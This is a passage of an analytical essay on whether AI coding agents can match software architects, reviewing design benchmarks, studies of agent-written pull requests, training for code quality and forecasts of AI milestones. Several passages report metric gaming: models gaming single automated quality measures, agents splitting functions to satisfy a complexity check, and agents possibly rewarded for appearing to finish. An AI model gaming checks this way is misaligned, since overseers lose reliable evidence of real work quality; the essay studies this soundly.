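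They also report that a program's length predicts its structural decay almost perfectly. If decay means the number of code smells, this is partly arithmetic, since a program twice as long has twice as many places for a smell to occur. Stronger models may then look worse partly because they write more code. Contest problems are also a poor guide to architecture because each solution is a single file. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, both from 2025, so the trend could have changed since.

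*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Projects written entirely by AI were smaller, less complex and less coupled than projects in which people took part, and often had fewer smells for their size. But the researchers suspect that much of this simplicity is oversimplification, because the AI projects tended to leave out concepts from the customer's world. The anonymous waiting room would score well on measures like these because it has no concept of a fan, which keeps it small and leaves it with almost no dependencies.

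In SlopCodeBench, the average erosion of OpenAI's models fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's rose slightly, from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.75 for Opus 4.6 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models in the benchmark. Erosion isn't the same as coupling, but OpenAI's improvement suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically make structure worse. The companies' training choices are a more likely cause of these changes.

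### Agents in established projects

Ghimire and Damian set these experiments beside a study of real projects that found no architectural decline. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, identified 74 open-source Java projects whose files or change histories showed that developers had begun using coding agents, and matched them with 77 similar projects that showed no such signs. They took monthly snapshots of each project from six months before adoption to six months after, and compared how the two groups changed. Comparing changes removes differences that existed from the start and trends that affected both groups.

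A scanner called Arcan counted four architectural smells: circular dependencies, parts that depend on less stable parts, oversized parts, and hubs that connect to too many others. Projects that adopted agents grew by 12.8% more than the others, but their smells increased by only 1.1%, well within the range that chance could produce.

The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam point out that this was because the program grew while the existing problems remained. They advise researchers to report raw counts as well as densities, since the density alone would suggest that agents had improved the architecture.

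The finding of "no change" is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% fall in the number of smells to an 11% rise. At the top of that range, smells would be growing nearly as fast as the code. The scanner also ran out of memory and failed on some of the largest projects, where architecture may matter most.

Larsen and Moghaddam modeled their study on an earlier one by He and colleagues, which looked at 806 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor. Complexity rose by 41%, and warnings from a tool that scans for faulty code rose by 30%. The amount of code grew by 28.6%, barely less than the warnings but clearly less than complexity.

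Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write complicated code within each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between the parts. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why their result differs from He's result, and it fits SlopCodeBench, where the measured damage is inside functions. The Java projects that adopted agents were also about six years old on average, so people had set the boundaries long before agents were introduced, whereas in SlopCodeBench agents had to set the boundaries themselves, and nobody reviewed the result.

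*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked what happened to agents' changes after maintainers accepted them. The data cover 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can merge or refuse, from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the rest. The merge rates in this table come from Kraishan's counts, and the last column shows how often a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, followed within 90 days.

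| Author | Merged | Reverts within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Kraishan concludes that the agents differ so much that treating AI-written code as a single category makes little sense.

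Codex's merge rate looks far better than METR's results, but METR gave each agent one attempt at a problem someone else had picked. In the field, developers choose which tasks to hand over and can steer the agent while it works. Kraishan acknowledges that people may give agents small, well-specified tasks, and that the data can't separate the effect of task choice from that of code quality. The comparison with people is also loose, because all the human changes come from 810 projects that agents also worked on, but only 29% of the agents' changes come from those projects. Codex may therefore have had easier projects as well as easier tasks.

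Kraishan's figures on later maintenance call for the caution about densities that Larsen and Moghaddam recommend. Kraishan measures follow-up work by counting later changes to the most heavily edited file and dividing by the size of the original pull request. Claude Code scores by far the lowest, but its median pull request is 495 lines long, against 52 for people. Three later edits would work out to 0.6 per 100 lines for a typical Claude Code pull request and 5.8 for a typical human one, close to the reported medians of 0.5 and 5.3. Claude Code's apparent advantage may therefore come almost entirely from the size of its pull requests.

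Reverts are only a rough measure of design quality. Kraishan counts them by searching the messages on later changes to the same file for mentions of a revert, so the count can include reverts of somebody else's work and miss rewrites that aren't labeled as reverts. People also tend to revert changes that break something soon after they go in, but design flaws can take longer to appear. The ticket company took a year to discover what was wrong with its waiting room, and by then it had no earlier version worth going back to.

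## Whether the missing part is judgement, context or responsibility

An agent might design the anonymous waiting room because it lacks the judgement to tell a sound design from one that merely passes its tests, or because nobody gave it the context about the bots. Better training would fix the first problem and better information the second. Tomassetti argues that even a brilliant agent shouldn't have the job, because it can't be held responsible for its decisions.

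### Judgement and easy checking

Agents need the least judgement on tasks that are easy to check. On these tasks, developers can use tests to train the model and test scores to decide which training methods to keep, and the agent can use tests to correct its own work. If several agents write the tests, they are less likely to all overlook the same mistake.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt orders tasks by who can check them. Applied to the ticket service, his ordering might look like this:

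| Who can check the result | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent, cheaply, as it works | No seat sells twice |
| The developer during training, but not readily the agent | The design can absorb six changes that the developer has kept secret |
| Nobody, without great effort or delay | The company is still happy with the design in five years |

He thinks the gap in difficulty between the top two rows is much larger than the gap between the bottom two. If so, agents gain more from correcting themselves as they work than from training on the task. A developer who rewarded good designs in training would give agents only the smaller benefit.

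The two large software projects belong in the top row. Greenblatt's agents did three to twelve months of useful work on them, but the code quality was low. In one, the agents' program had beaten or nearly beaten a sizeable closed-source product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure it and what infrastructure to use, so the agents didn't make all the early decisions themselves.

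On his smaller research projects, he often compensated for the agents' poor judgement by having them do the job more thoroughly, which meant a lot of low-value work. He believes their judgement is improving more slowly than their general skill, but he doesn't measure the difference, and all of this is one researcher's observation from early 2026. He also suspects that some of what looks like stupidity comes from badly chosen rewards. If training rewarded agents for appearing to finish, better rewards might remove part of the problem quite quickly.

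Pan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure judgement directly in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026). They searched records of agents' work on software and machine-learning tasks for points where the work could have gone in either of two directions and later events showed which was better. A model reads the record up to that point and chooses a direction. The benchmark has 502 questions. When human reviewers who had seen the outcomes gave a clear verdict, they agreed with the benchmark's answer in 170 of 172 cases. Each model answers every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and has to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

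Scores depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0%, which is close to guessing, when the evidence would emerge only after more work. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol its largest reasoning allowance instead of its smallest lowered its overall score by only 0.2 points. Judgement was also distinct from coding ability. The four models with the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified were within four points of one another there, but 10.7 points apart on this test.

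The 21.0% may not mean much, because if nothing in the record favours either direction, a good architect would have to guess too. The 62.3% is more worrying, because the models had the deciding fact and still often chose wrongly. That result probably overstates how often they err in ordinary work, since Pan and colleagues removed any question that every judge model could answer from the wording of the options alone. The consequences of the decisions also appeared within a single agent run, whereas the ticket company came to regret its waiting room only after a year.

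### Training for better designs

In 2026 several groups looked for ways to reward good judgement in training.

Pan and colleagues gave a teacher model the right direction and had it explain the choice, then trained a second model on the explanations. They report that the second model chose better directions on tasks it hadn't seen and completed more software tasks from start to finish. So a model can learn judgement from hindsight, at least the kind that proves right or wrong within a few hours.

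Training a coding model on tests normally gives equal credit to every solution that passes, however ugly the code. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed this at the electronics company Xiaomi, in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. Their model attempts each task 16 times. A grader model then inspects the attempts and ranks those that passed, based on whether the approach suits the problem and the changes are precise, minimal, free of side effects and consistent with the surrounding code.

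Suppose a model makes four attempts and three pass. Ordinary training gives each of the three a credit of 0.25 and the failure −0.75. If the grader rates one solution excellent, another nearly as good, and the third worse because it includes a rewrite nobody asked for, their credits become 0.36, 0.32 and 0.07. These still add up to 0.75, so the model learns to prefer cleaner solutions without learning less from success overall.

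Claude Opus 5 compared the results on 30 tasks without knowing which training method had produced which solution. It scored the new method's solutions an average of 4.03 out of 5 for quality and the ordinary method's 3.70. Among solutions that passed the tests, the new method won 69.8% of comparisons. But Opus 5 applied the same five criteria as the grader, and no person checked whether the code was better. The comparison also came just as the ordinary method's results were getting worse. Its pass rate had dropped from 58.5% to 50.2% in eight training steps, while the new method's was 62.2%.

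Xiaomi has since used the method in training its MiMo-V2.6 models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters, so training for code quality has already reached industrial scale. But the criteria mostly reward fitting a change neatly into an existing program. They penalise unrelated restructuring, which is sensible for a bug fix, but an agent that learned never to restructure would be badly prepared for SlopCodeBench, where it has to build on its own early decisions.

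Another possible reward is whether people in real projects keep the code. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) reports a call for this kind of data. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered about 152,000 tasks that users had given the coding agent OpenHands. They tried to trace how many of the agent's lines remained when the project accepted each change, but succeeded for only 4% of the tasks.

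They then trained "critics", models that predict whether a piece of work will succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 at predicting which code would survive, while the best critic trained with real data scored 0.69. This supports the suspicion that passing tests and pleasing maintainers are different skills. But extra training on work chosen by the critic raised a coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified only from 46.6% to 47.8%, or six more problems out of 500. Training on work whose code had fully survived raised it to 50.4%. Code counted as surviving if its lines lasted until the change was merged, so it can still cause trouble a year later.

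Research papers have a longer public record than most design decisions, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a model on how the scientific community responded to them. The model's judgement carried over to papers from later years and to fields it wasn't trained on. This is evidence against Greenblatt's view that taste transfers poorly, although predicting which papers scientists will value is a different task from deciding how to divide up a ticket service.

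Developers can also make part of design easier to check while the agent works. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had a program measure the code after each change. If an altered function had more than six independent paths, the agent received a message to simplify it. On SlopCodeBench, these messages reduced GPT-6 Luna's average erosion to almost zero, compared with 0.70 when it received a general reminder. Averaged over the problems, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, whereas Orlanski and colleagues' written instructions had improved the initial code but generally did not slow its decay.

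The agents had largely satisfied the measure by cutting long functions into pieces, not necessarily by finding better structures. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them, 82 to 92% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench disappeared for three of the four models. Some of the change was real, since the total number of branches in those models' code fell by 14 to 21%. But the agents didn't pass detectably more hidden tests, and Chapados and colleagues can't rule out that they passed slightly fewer.

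Complexity may be the wrong thing for developers to reduce. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) traces agents' later difficulties to tests they had broken earlier and never repaired, rather than to code that was harder to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that agents' code is harder to build on than human code, but the usual measures of maintainability generally don't explain why.

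Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that models tend to game any single automated measure of quality, in some cases by learning to write trivial code. Kadam also tested 66 of the techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, against simply generating several answers and keeping the one that an automatic scan ranked best. One technique did better, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse.

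Kadam also found that, across 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, the opposite of the trend that Zhu and colleagues reported. If that holds for architecture too, judgement may improve with general ability, and AI developers may not need a separate training reward for it. But Kadam's measure of maintainability covers qualities such as naming, complexity and style, not decisions such as whether a queue should have access to people's names. None of these groups trained a model on how much work a design made for its owners over months of changing requirements.

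### Context

Jahić (2026), in *The contextual gap in GenAI for software engineering*, thinks that expectations of AI are misplaced because models lack context, and that technical weakness has little to do with it. If the people commissioning a system don't know what they want, the model doesn't have that information either. It fills the gaps with assumptions, as a person would, but may not state them. He cites a 2025 study at Ericsson in which 18 practitioners saw little benefit from language models on complex tasks that needed specialised knowledge or deeper architectural thinking. Missing context or missing skill could equally explain this finding.

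If the missing part is context, an agent given everything the architect knows should produce designs about as good as the architect's. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) came closer than most to supplying that much information. They worked in a large industrial software organisation where about 15 architects and senior developers did design work. Their agent reads a catalogue of the organisation's systems, diagrams of how these connect, document templates, and a folder of background for each feature, such as requirements and suppliers' specifications.

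The researchers removed 13 existing design documents and anything derived from them, then had the agent write each one again from what was left. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the agent's 13 versions, 19 documents that people had written before the new tools arrived, and 13 from the transition.

| | Written by people | Rewritten by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 78% | 100% |
| Consistency | 55% | 93% |
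| Links from decisions to requirements and reasons | 44% | 79% |
| Understandable without other documents | 77% | 94% |
| Overall | 58% | 89% |
| Standard deviation of overall scores, in points | 19.2 | 3.8 |

The 13 originals were better than the average human document, so it is fairer to compare each with its replacement. The median score then rises from 67% to 89%, with 11 of the 13 documents improving. Scores rose most where the originals were weakest. Klatt and colleagues credit the agent most clearly with the improvement in consistency, because it could check every component against the shared catalogue, a chore people tend to skip.

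Some faults remained because information was still missing. Seven of the 13 new documents had no references to the organisation's requirement tickets because the agent couldn't open the system that held them. Connecting the agent to that system should help. Other faults appeared when 13 practitioners each spent half an hour generating and reviewing a document. Nine found or suspected at least one definite error, and in one case the agent had described the wrong component. The four who found nothing wrong lacked both time and knowledge of the feature, so it is hard to treat their reviews as approval.

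The scores call for caution. Sonnet 4.6 scored each document only once, could see a label saying that an agent had written the new ones, and belongs to the same family as the models that did most of the writing. Even a perfect scorer would have judged the documents, not the designs they describe. Twelve of the 13 rewritten documents got full marks for explaining decisions and listing alternatives, but the template required at least one rejected alternative per decision, and an agent can easily invent a plausible one that nobody had considered.

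Klatt and colleagues say their study doesn't test design from scratch. People had made the main decisions before the agent started. The researchers also chose only features with plenty of background material, so they never compared rich context with poor context, and the templates and catalogue changed at the same time. The study shows that a well-informed agent can write up an architecture consistently, but leaves open whether the agent could have designed it.

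Supplying the context also took a lot of effort. The catalogue and diagrams took several months to build, and somebody has to keep filling the folders. This fits Tomassetti's complaint that listing the constraints is much of the work.

Earlier experiments suggest that information helps agents, but that they often fail to make good use of it. One worked example greatly improved o3's designs. However, GPT-5.5 lost track of gomplate functions it had already listed, and Greenblatt found that his agents weren't especially good at taking advice.

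The two explanations also overlap. An architect who has never heard of ticket bots can still ask what went wrong at the last big sale. Knowing to ask this takes judgement, and the answer provides context. Alex Gu, who led the work that MIT describes, wants AI systems to ask the user for clarification when it is needed.

Organisers could test whether an agent lacks judgement or context by comparing it blind with architects twice, first with a customer who volunteers nothing, then with new participants and every relevant fact in the brief. If the agent matches the architects only when it has all the facts, its weakness is in finding things out. If its designs are still worse with all the facts, giving it more documents won't fix the problem.

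### Responsibility

Tomassetti's argument about accountability in *Do Software Architects Still Matter in the Age of GenAI?* leaves some steps unstated. With those filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Architecture consists of trade-offs, and a trade-off is a decision to give some people less of what they want.
2. Somebody should bear the responsibility for such a decision.
3. Bearing responsibility means that others can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.
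4. Nobody can meaningfully penalise a machine.
5. So a machine can't be an architect.

The argument about responsibility concerns who is allowed to hold the architect's job. An AI system that can't be held responsible for a design might still choose the better one, just as a calculator can get sums right without being liable for a tax return.

Responsibility might still affect skill indirectly, because people who will have to live with a decision and defend it to angry promoters may think harder about it. This is a claim about performance, so a blind comparison of designs could test it. The effect may be limited, since the company bears most of the loss when a ticket sale fails, and the architect may have left by then.

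Klatt and colleagues' organisation already separates the skill from the role. Its agent proposes a document, which the responsible architect and a more senior one must approve. Putting a practitioner's name on the document transfers responsibility from the tool to a person. Eleven of the 13 practitioners flatly rejected using an agent's document that no human had reviewed.

This arrangement works only as well as the review. One participant warned that people sometimes skip it because the document looks so professional. Another used to ask whether a solution would work in production and now found himself checking whether the arrows were correct. A third, who had only clicked and asked a question, felt no ownership at all. Someone in that position can take the blame for a bad design but is unlikely to prevent one. As the agent becomes more capable, it will be harder to find signatories who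 could have spotted its mistakes.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would close the gap:

| If the missing part is | and models improve | and agents get the full context | and the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Designs get better, most slowly where mistakes take years to show | Agents still overlook facts they have | Designs are no better or worse |
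| Context | Agents still guess wrong about companies they don't know | Today's agents design about as well as architects | Little happens, unless the law affects what agents may read |
| Responsibility | People keep the job but have less to correct | People keep the job but have less to correct | Agents can take the job, or lose any chance of it, whatever their skill |

The law could let a company take responsibility for its AI architect's work, as it does for its other tools, and a human signature would then be optional for many systems. Or it could require a qualified person to approve certain designs, such as that of a hospital's records system, and that person would keep a job even if the AI's designs were consistently better.

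The existing evidence is consistent with agents lacking both judgement and context. They miss facts that are available to them, so information alone won't be enough, but some of their worst designs come from briefs that would have misled a person too. A company with good records could learn more by having agents design features that its architects haven't started, once with the records and once without, and comparing both versions with the architects' designs.

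## When forecasters expect it

No major forecast gives a date for architect-level AI. Forecasters instead give dates for related milestones, such as when an AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding agents. Several of these forecasts start from METR's time-horizon measurements, and anyone estimating a date for architects will be tempted to do the same.

### METR's series

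METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents try each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

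| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 61 hours |

The first four rows are estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took it from METR's data file in October. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and the October file puts Opus 4.5 slightly lower, at about 4.9 hours.

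The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

Even people close to the data have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half that a month later. She then raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, and doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to check it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. As of January, METR had timed people on only five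 of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

The individual horizons were imprecise well before that limit. METR's (2026) note on the metric's limitations gave Opus 4.5 an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours, and the note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The growth rate is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%.

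Doublings of the time horizon can differ in difficulty even when each takes the same amount of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30, and get steadily harder after that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from that easy stretch. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 can't be explained this way, although its error bars are very wide.

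### Success half the time

Few companies would want an architect whose projects failed half the time. The same curve also gives horizons for higher success rates, using a formula that METR (2026) set out in March:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The bracket equals 1 at 50% success, which leaves h, and a quarter at 80%. Metavert lists Opus 4.6 at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%, which makes β about 0.6. Putting 90% into the formula gives a horizon of about 18 minutes.

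Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4, from 49 minutes to 70. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance, and METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons over longer periods.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR found that, on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gave such an agent a design project would need to know in advance which group the project belonged to.

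### From 16 hours to a 500-hour project

Suppose a large design project takes a good architect 500 hours, or about three months. The longest horizon METR trusts is 16 hours, and doubling that five times gives 512 hours. The first row of this table shows when a model would have an even chance of completing such a project if the doublings start in May 2026, when METR gave its warning.

| Success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
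|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 months, mid-2027 | 20 months, early 2028 | 35 months, spring 2029 |
| 80% | 24 months, mid-2028 | 33 months, early 2029 | 58 months, early 2031 |

The second row assumes that β keeps its Opus 4.6 value. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, more than eight doublings short of 500 hours.

The starting pace matters more here than whether growth speeds up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, as the AI Futures Project's 2025 model allowed, five doublings would take 16 months instead of 20. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow down again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Companies have been using a rapidly growing share of their computing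 for it, and that share can't keep growing as fast once it is large.

### Why this is no date for the architect level

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. The contractors also start with little context, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire, not for somebody who knows the project. Architects are paid largely for knowing the project. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

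The starting point depends heavily on the kind of task. Greenblatt's factor of 20 for easily checked software tasks raises it from 16 hours to 320. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would then reach 500 hours in less than three months. In the same Redwood Research essay, he estimated that horizons for tasks picked at random from inside AI companies are two to three times shorter than METR's. Starting from the resulting five to eight hours, reaching 500 would take 24 to 26 months.

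Design might be further off than either. METR warns in its note on limitations that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured the horizon for design, but if it were a hundred times shorter than for METR's tasks, a model would start at about ten minutes and need nearly four years.

This kind of discount also assumes that the gap stays the same size. Greenblatt thought in the spring that the gap for companies' internal tasks wasn't growing rapidly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer data from OpenAI and Google to argue that it is. By his account, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, agents could keep improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, and no fixed discount would convert a date for clean tasks into a date for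 messy ones.

Cotra raises a different doubt, about whether very long tasks exist. A person debugging one test can't usefully share the job, but a team can split a month-long project into pieces. If most projects that take many months are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents acting as managers. She doesn't think this would fully work, because somebody has to divide the project. She guesses it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough that people with no view of the whole could build it.

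The work in those two months is architecture. Cotra's argument therefore makes it more plausible that agents will soon build very large systems, but it leaves dividing up the work as one of the few long tasks that nobody can split into smaller ones.

METR has since tried tasks that are closer to design. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

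Designing a test resembles an architect's work in that the brief is loose and only experts can judge the result. The zero suggests that a model can have a long time horizon on clean tasks and still design poorly. It doesn't show that models are worse than the average designer, because METR's staff have high standards and presumably discard many human ideas too.

### Whether each milestone needs an architect

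A forecast of another milestone is informative about architects only if AI couldn't reach that milestone without designing as well as an above-average one.

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A person could still give that coder the design to work from. The coder would have to structure its own code well enough to finish, but it wouldn't have to decide what to build, which is the decision the ticket company got wrong.

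The automated coder has a looser definition. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) sets the threshold at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company might choose to keep the AI simply because it writes so much code, and the company's researchers would still be there to decide how the software is structured. AI could therefore meet this definition with designs that are tolerable but no better than average.

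Parity in AI research is more demanding. Cotra introduced the idea, and Greenblatt applies it to the leading AI company, counting as "humans" everyone there who can program or has done machine-learning research. The company reaches parity when it would do better to dismiss all of them than to go back to the AI of 2020. Without these people, nobody with technical knowledge would be left to correct a bad design, so the AI systems would have to handle architecture themselves. They could still do it worse than a good human and compensate by quickly rebuilding whatever became too hard to change. Greenblatt's definition allows for this, since people may still add value in some areas at parity. He uses "full automation" for the point where losing them would slow the work by only about 5%, and gives that a slightly lower chance than parity.

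The superhuman AI researcher is a newer milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. An AI system that matched those researchers would need excellent judgement about experiments. Whether it would also design a durable ticket service depends on how well judgement carries over between fields, and the evidence on that is mixed.

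Top-expert-dominating AI, the most ambitious milestone here, is the only one that settles the question. It is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it would beat an above-average architect unless architecture were one of the exceptions. A forecaster's date for it is therefore also their latest date for AI reaching the architect level. No milestone here provides an earliest date, because an AI system could design ordinary systems well, given the same brief as a human, years before any company could dismiss its engineers.

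### The dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and the median of three forecasters at FutureSearch was 2033. The next month, Lifland revised his two models, which moved their medians about two years further into the future. The group later found a programming error that had made one model's date about nine months too early.

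In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts again. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They had shortened their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

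By a rough calculation, going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take nearly 11 doublings. At four months each, they would end in late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The earlier date presumably comes from other assumptions, such as doublings getting faster as AI helps to build AI.

The required horizon is also a guess. In 2025 Jurkovic thought 1.5 months might be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's central estimate was ten years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and also tried using revenue. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

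In November, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's update that month, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. If those odds are right, architect-level AI by then is at least as likely.

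The November forecast combines several methods. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also reran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's report, which gave a median of February 2027. But even in the most bullish version of the model, such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance, so this median comes from unusual simulations. The group also says it published quickly and may have made errors.

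Some people who found the report alarming still gave lower odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if there still wasn't one at the end of 2028.

Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts for parity are older. In the spring, Greenblatt gave parity about a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031, and he quoted Cotra's median as early 2030. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's report was well outside his expectations. He might therefore give earlier dates now.

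The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and investors. An AI could also meet this target without being a good software architect.

| Who | Milestone | Date | Given in | Condition |
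|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | April 2026 | Depends on an assumed horizon requirement |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April | August 2026 | Depends less on time horizons |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | About 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | Spring 2026 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
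| Cotra, quoted by Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | By spring 2026 | Definition comparable to Greenblatt's |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 | 2026 | A target |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 | The same |

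The condition about a slowdown matters because an actual slowdown would make the November dates too early without showing that the reasoning behind them was wrong. Amodei had called for a voluntary slowdown before METR's report appeared, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

Subtracting one median in the table from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between milestones. Suppose a first milestone is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and a second takes another 1, 2 or 9 years after that. Each step has a median of 2 years, but the median for reaching the second milestone is 10 years, 8 years later than the median for the first, because one slow step is enough to delay it. Greenblatt makes this point about his own forecasts. His medians for parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, which puts the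 latter around mid-2034. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the step between them to take about 1.75 years.

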